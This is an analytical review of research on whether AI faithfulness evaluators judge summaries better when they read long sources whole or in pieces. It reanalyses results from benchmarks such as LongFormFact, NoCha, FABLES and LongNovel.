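| GPT-4o | Mean | 64.1% | 63.3% |
| GPT-4o | Minimum | 63.1% | 62.5% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | Mean | 62.3% | 63.3% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | Minimum | 63.5% | 62.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mean | 57.0% | 55.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Minimum | 61.7% | 56.9% |

Evaluators agreed better with human judges when given the whole text in five of the six rows. All the rows use the same summaries, so they are not independent tests. For MiniCheck, whether the whole text does better depends on the rule. The gap is largest for Llama, which fits its apparent tendency to accept claims too readily.

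For individual datasets, the rule for combining sentence scores into a summary score mattered more than how the evaluator read the source. When GPT-4o read whole texts, replacing the mean with the minimum raised its result on arXiv from 57.6% to 73.1% and lowered its result on ChemSumm from 63.4% to 51.4%. On arXiv, a summary is labelled unfaithful if any sentence is faulty, so the minimum fits the labels. With the mean, a summary with one faulty sentence in six would still score 0.83.

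Zhong and Litman (2025), in *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency*, probably had the same problem. They classed a summary as faithful if its mean score was above 0.5. On the arXiv summaries, GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 51.9% at this threshold, but an area under the ROC curve of 79.0%. GPT-4o could rank the summaries fairly well, but the threshold probably put nearly all of them in the same class. Many of the results near 50% in the LongFormFact tables may have the same cause. Balanced accuracy at a fixed threshold can therefore easily miss a real difference between two ways of reading the document.

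Wan and colleagues also tried splitting the sources into fixed-size pieces for GPT-4o on six of the datasets. The average was 59.6% with pieces of 1,024 tokens, about the same as the 59.4% for whole texts. Larger pieces gave lower averages, with 53.7% at 2,048 tokens, 49.6% at 4,096 and 51.0% at 8,192. The researchers suggest that smaller inputs may help the model.

The results for the larger pieces are hard to believe. An average QMSum transcript has about 1,700 tokens, so with pieces of 8,192 tokens GPT-4o should have read almost every transcript whole. Yet its balanced accuracy on QMSum was 50.0% with those pieces and 64.3% with the whole text, so something other than the cutting must have changed. The row for natural boundaries in the same table also appears to be wrong, because its figures match those for Llama-3.1-8B instead of GPT-4o.

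### What happened when the documents changed places

An evaluator that uses its whole input equally well should give the same verdicts whatever order the documents come in. Wan and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o. They ranked each source's articles or sections by their similarity to the summary, placed the most similar one first, in the middle or last, and ran the model on the whole text again. The table gives its balanced accuracy with the original order, then the change in points with each new order.

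| Dataset | Original order | Most similar first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNews | 52.2% | +7.8 | +4.5 | +4.5 |
| PubMed | 80.1% | +3.1 | +3.8 | +5.4 |
| arXiv | 57.6% | −1.0 | −2.5 | −0.6 |
| ChemSumm | 63.4% | −1.8 | −6.0 | −3.7 |
| DiverseSumm | 57.4% | −2.4 | −2.0 | −0.9 |

The largest change was between 2.4 and 7.8 points, depending on the dataset, even though only the order of the documents differed. Wan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is prone to the "lost in the middle" effect as an evaluator. They therefore recommend judging the summary against each document separately and taking the maximum score, which does not depend on document order. This method was only slightly less accurate than judging against the whole text at once.

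The table gives only weak evidence that putting the most similar document in the middle, in particular, affects accuracy. Accuracy was lowest with that document in the middle on arXiv and ChemSumm, but not on the other three datasets. On PubMed and MultiNews, every new order raised accuracy. Wan and colleagues reported the average size of the change, which was 3.8 points for the middle, 3.2 for first place and 3.0 for last place, but this measure doesn't distinguish gains from losses. Average accuracy across the five datasets was 62.1% for the original order, 63.3% for first place, 61.7% for the middle and 63.1% for last place.

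Some of the change may not come from order. GPT-4o's results changed by up to 3.9 points on the three datasets where the text apparently stayed the same. The range of 2.4 to 7.8 points also includes only the largest of three changes for each dataset, which would be well above zero by chance alone. In the scientific papers, reordering the sections also breaks up the argument, so results could change because the text is harder to follow. MultiNews and DiverseSumm are better tests of the effect of order because their articles come in random order anyway. Results changed least on DiverseSumm, which is by far the larger of the two.

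The case for judging documents separately depends most on MultiNews, where separate documents had their largest advantage, 7.8 points. Putting the most relevant article first raised the whole-text result by the same amount, to the 60.0% that separate documents achieved. The original order was random, so an unlucky order may partly explain the poor whole-text result. Judging documents separately would make sense for an evaluator with a strong position effect, but these results don't establish that GPT-4o has one.

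Judging each article or section separately also can't remove every position effect, because each one has its own beginning, middle and end. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026) asked language models to rate how similar two documents were and varied where they differed. The position of the difference affected the ratings even in documents of five sentences or fewer. Rating similarity is a different task from checking faithfulness, but the result suggests that position can matter in pieces of any practical size.

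Some newer models also show position effects on long inputs. At 64,000 tokens, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of reasoning tasks placed at the end of the input but only 8% of those in the middle, according to *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026). That is a good reason to split documents when the evaluator uses a model like this. A simple test before evaluating whole texts is to shuffle the documents or sections of some sources and count how many verdicts change.

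Separate judging also costs more. Wan and colleagues spent about $80 on GPT-4o when they split the sources and $37 when they did not.

### One evaluator on eleven collections

In the second study, Zhong and Litman tested eleven evaluators on 1,553 summaries from four benchmarks. Their main results obscure a comparison between two evaluators that differ only in how they read the source. Both use Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and re-weight summary sentences as StructScore does. One gives the model the whole source if it fits in 32,000 tokens, which the average source in every collection does. The other splits the source at discourse boundaries first.

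The next table gives the Pearson correlation between each evaluator's scores and the share of each summary that human annotators found faithful. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relation.

| Benchmark and collection | Summaries | Words per source | Whole text | Cut at discourse boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiverSumm, government reports | 147 | 2,008 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
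| DiverSumm, scientific papers | 146 | 4,407 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Ramprasad, US bills | 100 | 1,681 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Ramprasad, medical papers | 100 | 1,797 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| LongEval, short stories | 40 | 7,457 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| LongEval, medical papers | 40 | 3,888 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| UniSumEval, government reports | 182 | 6,296 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| UniSumEval, medical papers | 193 | 3,187 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
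| UniSumEval, short stories | 217 | 6,083 | 0.13 | −0.06 |
| UniSumEval, media interviews | 194 | 1,618 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| UniSumEval, council meetings | 194 | 978 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

Cutting the source lowered the correlation in nine collections, raised it in one and left it unchanged in one. Several of these changes could be chance on their own, but if cutting made no difference, at least nine of the ten changes would go the same way only about 2% of the time. This favors reading the whole text and is better evidence than the 0.8 points for GPT-4o.

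The one exception, the scientific papers in DiverSumm, is also among the collections on which splitting at discourse boundaries helped the small MiniCheck model in the earlier study. The small model has to split documents anyway, so discourse boundaries replaced other boundaries there, whereas for the larger model they replaced an undivided text.

Although the combined figures for DiverSumm suggest the opposite conclusion, most of the gain they show from cutting the source does not come from better separating faithful from unfaithful summaries of the same kind of document. Cutting the source raised the combined area under the ROC curve from 60.8% to 89.7%, but the area fell from 77.6% to 77.0% within the government reports and rose from 72.8% to 79.1% within the scientific papers. The combined figure also rewards an evaluator for scoring one collection higher than the other, if that collection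 contains more faithful summaries.

This comparison covers one model and one way of splitting documents, so it can't show that every way of splitting would do worse. It also doesn't explain why splitting did harm. The evaluator may have missed evidence spread across two pieces, or it may have wrongly accepted more claims because it had more pieces to compare them with.

### Agreement on summaries by stronger models

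Most of the LongFormFact summaries come from outdated models. UniSumEval, the largest benchmark in the second study, includes summaries from several generations of models. BART and T5 are small summarizers that predate large language models. The open models are Phi-2, Mistral-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mixtral, and the proprietary ones are GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1. Zhong and Litman calculated the Pearson correlation with human scores separately for each group.

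| Evaluator | What it reads | BART and T5 | Open models | Proprietary models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Whole text | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Whole text | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | Whole text | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| AlignScore | Pieces of 350 tokens | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.04 |
| MiniCheck | Pieces of 500 tokens | 0.24 | 0.28 | −0.02 |

The evaluators that read whole texts agreed better with human judges on summaries by the two weaker groups. They are also larger or more recent models, so the advantage may not come from reading the whole text. On summaries by the strongest group, the advantage almost disappeared, and only Gemini, of the eleven evaluators, had a statistically significant correlation with the human judges.

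Part of the drop may be an effect of the statistic. Stronger summarizers make fewer mistakes, so most of their summaries have nearly the same human score, which leaves little variation for an evaluator to predict. But the evaluators also missed most of the mistakes that annotators had found. The next table compares three evaluators that use a large language model (GPT-4o, Gemini and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B) with three that apply small models to selected or fixed-size passages (INFUSE, AlignScore and MiniCheck). It gives the average share of sentences each group judged correctly. Unfounded sentences contain material that isn't in the source.

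| Summaries by | Evaluators | Faithful sentences accepted | Unfounded sentences rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART and T5 | Whole text | 91% | 64% |
| BART and T5 | Passages | 89% | 51% |
| Proprietary models | Whole text | 97% | 7% |
| Proprietary models | Passages | 68% | 37% |

On the older summaries, the whole-text group was better in both columns. On summaries by the proprietary models, it accepted almost everything. Both groups had a balanced accuracy, which weights the two columns equally, of about 52% on these summaries, hardly better than guessing. The whole-text group raised fewer false alarms but caught fewer errors, so it was more lenient but no better at telling faithful sentences from unfaithful ones.

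Needle tests don't cover unfounded sentences, like claim F in the library example. GPT-4's summary of one story, for instance, said that the story explores isolation, adaptation and the ethical dilemmas of colonization. Most evaluators accepted this sentence, but annotators marked it as unfounded because the text never explicitly mentions these themes. Many readers would still call it a fair interpretation. More context may not help much with errors like this, because the difficulty is deciding how much interpretation to allow.

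The evaluators also did badly on some plain errors that required context to detect. GPT-3.5 described Starrett Blade, the hero of another story, as a space pirate. The story's first sentence can give that impression, but later passages show that he hunts pirates. Only GPT-4o, with the whole story in its prompt, and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, with the source split at discourse boundaries, caught the error.

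### Combining the pieces before the verdict

An evaluator can also divide the source without judging each piece separately. *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection* (Liu et al.) describes a small model that does this.

1. It cuts the source into up to 32 pieces and the summary into up to 8, each of 256 tokens.
2. RoBERTa, a small language model similar to BERT, turns each piece into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content.
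3. An attention layer relates all 40 vectors to one another and merges them into one.
4. From this single vector, the model predicts whether the summary contains a hallucination.

Unlike the maximum rule, this design can combine evidence from two pieces, provided their vectors preserve the relevant details. For claim B, that the library stayed shut for just over six months, the vectors for two distant pieces would have to preserve the dates 3 March and 10 September. Each vector represents 256 tokens, so it may well lose a date.

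Liu and colleagues trained and tested their model on summaries of book chapters. In about half of the summaries, GPT-4o had inserted an error, either by adding an invented sentence or by rewriting one to contradict the original. They report that their model reached a balanced accuracy of 67.2% on 950 test summaries. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model from 2024 that read the whole chapter, reached 57.4%. RefChecker, which used GPT-4o-mini to check each claim separately, reached 54.0%.

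The small model's lead over GPT-4o-mini is uncertain. Liu and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 67.2% for it, but their precision and recall figures imply about 58%. The same calculation reproduces their figures for GPT-4o-mini and RefChecker to within 0.2 points, so the 67.2% may come from a different threshold. At 58%, the small model would be level with GPT-4o-mini, though more than 20 times as fast on their hardware. AlignScore's precision and recall imply about 52%, close to guessing, so taking the highest score from 350-token pieces apparently helped little on these chapters.

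The test has no human labels, and an evaluator could solve some of it without reading the source. In one published example, GPT-4o changed a summary of Machiavelli to say that mercenaries are essential and that a ruler should always rely on them, but the next sentence still says they are unreliable. A model could learn to notice such contradictions within the summary. The small model had 1,000 training examples to learn from, while GPT-4o-mini had none.

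### How far can human labels settle the question?

These comparisons treat human labels as correct, but annotators often disagree about long documents. Zhong and Litman list chance-corrected agreement for each of their benchmarks, where 0 is the level expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.52 for the scientific papers and government reports in DiverSumm, 0.60 for UniSumEval and between 0.53 and 0.74 for LongEval. In the Ramprasad benchmark, it was only 0.17 between two attorneys and 0.11 between two medical doctors.

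Some human labels are plainly wrong. Zhong and Litman examined the 200 sentences in DiverSumm whose labels evaluators most often disagreed with, at least nine out of ten in each case. Annotators had marked 177 of these sentences as free of errors, but many were incomplete or ungrammatical, such as one that breaks off after the words "the implications of". An evaluator that rejects such a sentence is marked wrong for a defensible verdict. If whole-text evaluation corrected a few mistakes of other kinds, this noise could easily hide the improvement.

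New labels for single sentences suggest that evaluators are better than they appear in the LongFormFact results. For *Averaging Bias*, an annotator judged 492 sentences from 100 summaries in four benchmarks, including DiverSumm, without seeing the original labels. The open model Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark, and Llama-3.1-8B on up to 29%. The disagreement rate is more forgiving than balanced accuracy because most sentences are faithful, but it doesn't depend on a rule for combining sentence-level judgments.

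Current models come close to human agreement on at least one related task. In *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark of long-document understanding, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 matched human labels for factual consistency in about 91% of cases. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.79 and 0.78, respectively. The annotators' majority agreement rate was 92%, so the labels may leave little room for improvement. These results compare models with one another, so they don't show whether the models would do better with a whole document or with pieces.

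As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the LongFormFact comparison with 2026's leading models. The existing results come from GPT-4o as it was in October 2024 and from two much smaller models. Even the longest sources, those in DiverseSumm, average only about 10,000 tokens, or 1% of a current context window. Newer models use long inputs far better than GPT-4o did, which should favor evaluators that read the whole text. But current summarizers make fewer and subtler errors, so a new study would need many more summaries to collect enough unfaithful ones, and annotators willing to read every source in full.

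## What happens when the source is a whole novel?

The novels that Karpinska and colleagues collected average 127,000 tokens, while the longest sources in the comparisons so far averaged about 10,000. In two studies from 2024, evaluators did better with a whole novel than with a few retrieved passages, though they still made many mistakes. In a benchmark from August 2026, the best model was about as accurate with 100,000 tokens of fiction as with 16,000, but it misjudged about one summary in five at both lengths.

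### Why fiction is hard to check

Novels often leave readers to infer facts from clues hundreds of pages apart, whereas a council report usually states them outright. Karpinska and colleagues tested models on the claim that Emily Sparrow, a character in *How to Solve Your Own Murder*, was pregnant with John's child and disappeared in 1966. The chapters set in 1966 leave open whether the father is John or Lord Gravesdown. Much later, John tells a woman named Annie that he is her grandfather. Annie's mother was Emily's baby, so the claim is true. Gemini Pro 1.5 was given the whole book and called the claim false on the grounds that the text never explicitly names the father. An evaluator that judged each chapter separately would have had even less evidence.

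Novels also contain statements that are false within the story because characters lie. When GPT-4o checked a claim about another novel, *Safe and Sound*, it reached the right verdict but quoted a character's lie as evidence. Under the maximum rule, such a passage could get a false claim accepted even if a later chapter exposes the lie.

For some claims about novels, no single passage is decisive. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) asked readers to label claims from summaries of novels and quote evidence for their labels. One reader could tell right away whether a claim about a book's themes was true, but had trouble finding a quotation that proved it. Another said an accurate citation for claims about writing style would be the whole book.

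### Retrieved passages or the whole book

Kim and colleagues recruited 14 people who had already read novels published in 2023 or 2024, so that nobody had to read a book just for the study. Five language models summarized 26 of the novels, and GPT-4 split the 130 summaries into 3,158 claims. The readers labeled each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify. They judged 91% of Claude 3 Opus's claims faithful, compared with 69% to 78% for the other four models. Refuting about half of the unfaithful claims required indirect reasoning.

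The researchers then tested evaluators on 723 claims about seven of the books, of which 654 were faithful and 69 unfaithful. GPT-4-Turbo judged each claim with four kinds of evidence:

- nothing from the book
- the readers' quotations
- five passages of up to 256 tokens, which a search formula called BM25 had ranked highest by the words they shared with the claim
- the whole book

Claude 3 Opus judged the claims only against the whole book. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. For the verdict "unfaithful", for example, precision is the share of the evaluator's "unfaithful" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of unfaithful claims that it finds.

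| Evidence | Evaluator | F1, faithful claims | F1, unfaithful claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-4-Turbo | 0.305 | 0.167 |
| Readers' quotations | GPT-4-Turbo | 0.675 | 0.259 |
| Five retrieved passages | GPT-4-Turbo | 0.779 | 0.249 |
| Whole book | GPT-4-Turbo | 0.932 | 0.386 |
| Whole book | Claude 3 Opus | 0.955 | 0.582 |

The high scores for faithful claims are less impressive than they look. Since nine-tenths of the claims are faithful, an evaluator that accepted every claim would score 0.950 on the faithful ones.

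If the scores cover all 723 claims, they imply that GPT-4-Turbo with retrieved passages caught about 41 of the 69 unfaithful claims but also rejected about 219 of the 654 faithful ones. With the whole book, it caught about 28 unfaithful claims and rejected about 47 faithful ones. The whole-book counts are rougher because the model's scores for the five summarizers don't quite fit its overall score. Balanced accuracy would be about 63% with passages and 67% with the whole book. The whole book's advantage came from fewer false alarms and was smaller than the F1 scores suggest. Claude 3 Opus did better on both counts, catching about 41 unfaithful claims and rejecting about 31 faithful ones, for a balanced accuracy of roughly 77%.

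The readers' quotations led to worse results than the whole book, even though people who knew the answer had picked them. The quotations averaged under 200 tokens, and Kim and colleagues suggest that the model needed more context to interpret them. Longer retrieved passages improved the results, but not to the level of Claude 3 Opus with the whole book.

Giving the evaluators the whole book did not solve the problem of scattered evidence either. Of the unfaithful claims that the two whole-book evaluators wrongly accepted, about 75% required reasoning across several parts of the book, compared with 63% of all unfaithful claims about these seven books.

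### Why both claims in a pair must be right

Karpinska and colleagues' NoCha benchmark has 1,001 pairs of claims written by readers of the books. Each pair has a true claim and a false one about the same point. In a pair about *The Tainted Cup*, the true claim is that a character called Nusis cannot work out which type of portal a key opens, and the false claim is that Nusis can. The key is actually the cure for a poison. A model is given the whole book with one claim at a time and gets credit only if it labels both claims in a pair correctly, so guessing would score 25%.

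This rule keeps a model from scoring well by chance or for the wrong reasons. One model rejected the true claim about Nusis on the grounds that the key had not been in a certain wooden chest, but did not dispute the chest when it judged the false claim. It labeled both claims false, which would have earned half the marks if each claim counted separately. The rule also penalizes models that are biased towards one answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right on 83.5% of false claims but only 55.3% of true ones, while Claude 3 Opus had the opposite bias.

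GPT-4o scored highest in June 2024, with 55.8% of pairs correct. It was right on about 77% of individual claims, so pair accuracy is much lower than balanced accuracy for the same performance. No open-weight model did better than guessing. New readers of six of the books agreed with 148 of 152 labels (97.4%), so the claims were not especially ambiguous.

Karpinska and colleagues also gave GPT-4o only the excerpts that BM25 ranked highest. The excerpts averaged 285 words each, and fifty of them made up 17% of a book on average.

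| What GPT-4o read | True claims right | False claims right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 excerpts | 33.7% | 90.0% | 28.2% |
| 25 excerpts | 57.5% | 81.7% | 44.1% |
| 50 excerpts | 65.7% | 79.6% | 49.7% |
| Whole book | 77.5% | 75.9% | 55.8% |

The last row covers only the 617 pairs about books that fitted in GPT-4o's context window. On the pairs that all the leading models attempted, GPT-4o scored 58.2% with the whole book and 51.0% with 50 excerpts.

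As in the test by Kim and colleagues, an evaluator with little context rejected many true claims. With more text, it accepted more true claims but also more false ones. Retrieval worked best when the evidence was in one place. With 50 excerpts, GPT-4o got 11 of the 15 pairs right when they needed a sentence or two of evidence, but only 24 of the 58 that needed the whole book.

The 2024 scores are out of date, but the newer ones are hard to compare with them. *CLIPPER* (2025) describes small open models fine-tuned on 19,000 synthetic claims about books. The best of them improved from 28% to 76% on the project's own test set and set a record on NoCha for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. In mid-2026, Wizwand's *SOTA Long narrative understanding QA benchmarks and papers with code* listed MiA-RAG's pair accuracy of 65.1% as the best result on NoCha. MiA-RAG is the retrieval system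 presented in *Mindscape-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation for Improved Long Context Understanding* (2025).

The 65.1% probably covers only a small public sample of classic novels, because Karpinska and colleagues keep the rest of the benchmark private. Most models have seen those classics in training, which makes the task easier.

### The same claims with less text

A model can fail on a novel because the text is long or because the inference is hard. To separate these two causes, Karpinska and colleagues used four short-story collections. For each claim, a model read either the relevant story alone or the entire collection. The stories averaged about 21,000 tokens and the collections about 129,000.

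With the entire collection instead of a single story, Claude 3 Opus's pair accuracy fell by as much as 44.5 points. GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had smaller but substantial drops, while the two Gemini models changed little. The claims were the same at both lengths, so the extra text must have caused the losses. But all the models also made many mistakes with a single story, which the length of the collection can't explain.

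The losses support splitting documents under favorable conditions. Each story is complete in itself, and the researchers knew which one the claim was about. But a novel's chapters depend on one another, and an evaluator has to find the relevant ones first.

Genre affected accuracy too. The six leading models of the time got 56.4% of pairs right for historical novels, 46.8% for contemporary novels, and 38.8% for speculative novels, where the author invents the rules of the world. The historical novels were longer on average than the contemporary ones, so length does not explain the gap between those two genres.

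### Planted errors and natural ones

*LongNovel* (2026) tests evaluators on whole summaries, with sources of four different lengths. It draws on 29 Chinese novels and BookSum, an older collection of English novel chapters with human-written summaries. The researchers prepared the sources and faithful summaries in three steps.

1. For every passage of 2,000 to 6,000 tokens from the Chinese novels, one annotator wrote a summary and two others revised it. The English chapters already had summaries.
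2. The researchers joined consecutive passages or chapters until the text reached about 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 or 100,000 tokens.
3. Gemini 3 Pro condensed the joined summaries to 900 words for the shortest texts and up to 1,500 for the longest. If the result scored below 4 out of 5 against the human version, the model tried again.

They obtained unfaithful summaries in two ways. To plant errors, they had GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite human summaries with up to three of eight kinds of error:

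- a wrong person, place or organization
- a wrong number
- a wrong relationship
- a statement turned into its opposite
- a changed event
- events in the wrong order
- a wrong cause
- an invented event

The natural errors came from summaries written by three models, GLM-4-9B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored these summaries and gave reasons, and Gemini 3 Flash made the final decision.

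The test set has 200 summaries at each of the two shorter lengths and 100 at each of the two longer ones, and half at every length are unfaithful. Two researchers checked 204 of the 600 by comparing unfaithful summaries with faithful versions and the source. Their agreement was 0.90, where 1 is perfect. Planted errors are much easier to spot this way, so a person who saw only one summary might miss errors that these two found. At 100,000 tokens, 42 of the 100 summaries came from the second method, so their labels were initially a model's judgments.

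### Accuracy from 16,000 to 100,000 tokens

Each evaluator read the full text and the full summary and gave a score from 0 to 5. A score of 3 or more counted as faithful. The table gives balanced accuracy for some of the models in *LongNovel*.

| Evaluator | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 78.5% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 78.5% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 74.0% |
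| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5% | 66.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 75.5% | 73.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 59.0% | 57.5% | 59.7% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 77.5% | 79.5% | 75.0% | 72.0% |

The data don't establish that the first three models perform worse as the text gets longer, although the researchers conclude that performance declines. At 100,000 tokens, the 95% confidence intervals are 75% to 90% for DeepSeek-v4-flash, 65% to 82% for GPT-5.2-chat and 58% to 76% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model's score at 16,000 tokens falls within its interval. Between the shortest and longest texts, one score rose by 4.5 points and the other two fell by 4.5 and 8.5 points, but the standard errors are about 5 points, so chance could explain any of these changes.

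The results for DeepSeek-v3 are better evidence that source length has an effect. The model caught 58% of unfaithful summaries at 16,000 tokens but only 36% at 100,000, while the share of faithful summaries it accepted rose from 93% to 98%. The 22-point drop is more than 2.5 times its standard error. The longer texts also had longer summaries and a different mix of planted and natural errors, so source length may not be the only cause.

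The added length does not explain most of the mistakes at 100,000 tokens. GPT-5.2-chat misjudged 21.5% of summaries at 16,000 tokens and 26% at 100,000, so about four-fifths of its error rate was already present with the shortest texts. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share was about three-quarters. DeepSeek-v4-flash did no worse at 100,000 tokens than at 16,000. Length could cause some of the errors at 16,000 tokens, which is about 12,000 words of English, but hard inferences and doubtful labels are more likely causes.

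Errors in the order of events were among the hardest to detect. GPT-5.2-chat identified 83% of wrong numbers but only 36% of ordering errors. An evaluator can often detect a wrong number from one passage, but it has to find both events to detect that they have been swapped.

Qwen3-32B was close to guessing at every length. Fine-tuning on texts of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens raised its accuracy at 100,000 tokens from 58% to 72%, so its main problem was not that it couldn't process the longer text. The gain may overstate its ability, because the training errors came from the same process as the test errors. After training on natural errors alone, its accuracy at 16,000 tokens was only 60.5%, compared with 77.5% after training on both kinds.

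Prompt order affected Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy more than length did. When the summary came before the text instead of after it, accuracy fell from 75.5% to 59% at 16,000 tokens and from 68% to 40% at 64,000.

Models' memory of the books could have helped on the English half of the test, which includes famous novels such as *Tess of the d'Urbervilles*. In *SagaScale* (2026), a test of questions about full-length novels, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 10.4% of the questions correctly without seeing the books, and GPT-4o answered 5.2%. Memory alone therefore seems to supply few details, although models may remember the most famous classics better.

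The researchers did not test Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the three leading models as of December 2026. The two newest models they did test, DeepSeek-v4-flash and GPT-5.2-chat, showed no clear drop in accuracy up to 100,000 tokens, but that is only about a tenth of the largest current context windows.

### What matched segments changed

*LongNovel* also compares evaluating the whole text at once with evaluating it in segments, for GPT-5.2-chat and DeepSeek-v3 at the two longer lengths.

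1. Cut the novel into blocks of 3,500 characters, and the summary into segments of about 75 characters without breaking sentences.
2. Match each summary segment to a similar block, moving only forwards through the story.
3. Give the model the segment with a wide window of text around the matching block.
4. If the model rejects the segment, ask again with the whole text. If it rejects the segment again, the whole summary counts as unfaithful.

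The windows were large, with an average input of 36,000 to 38,000 tokens for the 64,000-token texts and about 59,000 for the 100,000-token texts, so the model usually received more than half of the source. In each table cell, the first figure is for the whole text and the second is for segments.

| Evaluator and length | Faithful summaries accepted | Unfaithful summaries caught | Balanced accuracy |
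|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-chat, 64,000 | 82%, 80% | 80%, 86% | 81%, 83% |
| GPT-5.2-chat, 100,000 | 70%, 68% | 78%, 82% | 74%, 75% |
| DeepSeek-v3, 64,000 | 98%, 16% | 38%, 86% | 68%, 51% |
| DeepSeek-v3, 100,000 | 98%, 8% | 36%, 92% | 67%, 50% |

GPT-5.2-chat judged 100 summaries at each length. With segments, it got two more right at 64,000 tokens and one more at 100,000. Both segment scores are well within the confidence intervals for its whole-text scores, 73% to 88% and 65% to 82%, so the results are not evidence that segments helped. DeepSeek-v3's segment scores are both about 10 points below its whole-text intervals of 61% to 75% and 60% to 74%, so its losses are too large to be due to chance.

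The researchers attribute the difference to accumulating errors. A summary passes only if every segment does, so even a low rate of false alarms can cause many faithful summaries to fail. They argue that GPT-5.2-chat can handle the extra decisions because it makes fewer mistakes. DeepSeek-v3 passed just 16% of faithful summaries at 64,000 tokens. With 50 segments and independent errors, wrongly rejecting only 3.6% of faithful segments would produce that result. DeepSeek-v3 also became more accurate with larger summary segments, which fits this explanation.

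But DeepSeek-v3's lower overall accuracy does not explain why it rejected so many segments. When it judged whole summaries, it accepted 98% of the faithful ones, more than GPT-5.2-chat did. Its weakness was failing to catch errors, and only false alarms add up across segments. It must have become much stricter when it saw a sentence or two at a time. The scoring scale may be one reason, since a loosely worded phrase might lower a long summary's score by one point out of five but push a single sentence below the pass mark.

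The comparison also shows little about dividing the source, because the method rejects a summary only after the model has rejected a segment of it with the whole novel in the prompt. Missing context therefore can't have caused DeepSeek-v3's false alarms. Splitting the summary was the main change that could have caused them.

### When the right passage is known

In *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found the largest advantage from checking against a short piece of a novel instead of the whole book. They divided 16 novels, averaging about 100,000 tokens each, into chunks of 4,000 tokens. GPT-4o wrote questions about each chunk, and eight models, including GPT-4o, read the whole book and answered each question with a short summary. GPT-4o then judged whether each sentence of the answers was faithful.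 Its accuracy against expert labels was 52.9% when it read the whole book and 91.6% when it read only the chunk behind the question.

Part of this gap comes from the experiment's design. The chunk-based evaluator received the right chunk without having to search for it, which is impossible for an ordinary summary, and the two conditions used somewhat different evaluation methods. If the experts also judged the sentences against the chunk, as the design suggests, a sentence supported elsewhere in the novel would count as unfaithful. An evaluator that read the whole book and found that support would then be marked wrong for correctly accepting the sentence. The chunk-based evaluator classed 95% of the errors as material not in the text, a category that would also include true details from other chapters.

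Even when given the right chunk, the weaker GPT-4o mini scored only 64.3%, slightly below the 67.8% scored by paid crowd workers. Deng and colleagues found a large difference between models even when the models didn't have to search for the relevant passage or read a long input.

Newer models answer questions about fiction almost perfectly when they have the right chapter. In *Narrative World Model* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 176 questions correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 175. Gemini's result is more independent because Opus 4.8 also helped to vet the benchmark. With ordinary retrieval, both models scored only 17.6%. A purpose-built index of the story raised their scores to 89.8% and 84.1%, respectively. The hard part of these questions was selecting the evidence, which a model that reads the whole novel does not have to do in advance.

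## Does the summary still need to be split when the source is not?

An evaluator that reads the whole source can still give one verdict on the entire summary or a separate verdict on each sentence. Separate verdicts clearly help small evaluators, but it is much less certain that large ones need them.

The clearest comparison comes from two baselines in Zhong and Litman's study of StructScore. They ran the original MiniCheck twice on the same summaries, with the source split into 500-token pieces both times. One run scored each summary as a single claim, and the other scored each sentence separately and averaged the scores. The table gives the area under the ROC curve in percent.

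| Collection | Words per source | Sentences per summary | Whole summary | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, news | 361 | 1.0 | 75.0 | 79.6 |
| CNN/DailyMail, news | 519 | 2.7 | 72.6 | 71.0 |
| MultiNews | 669 | 6.8 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| QMSum | 1,139 | 3.0 | 45.3 | 60.7 |
| GovReport | 2,008 | 15.1 | 70.3 | 83.2 |
| LegalSumm | 2,874 | 8.4 | 61.3 | 61.1 |
| arXiv | 4,407 | 6.2 | 61.8 | 78.7 |
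| ChemSumm | 4,612 | 7.4 | 52.9 | 59.7 |
| **DiverSumm average** | | | **55.8** | **68.0** |

The average covers the five DiverSumm collections, which are all those in the table except XSum, CNN/DailyMail and LegalSumm.

*CREDENCE* (2026), which describes a system for splitting claims, suggests that a single verdict can go wrong because strong evidence for two parts of a claim can outweigh a contradiction in the third. In a summary of the council's report on the library, several correct sentences about dates and repairs could hide a wrong sum of money.

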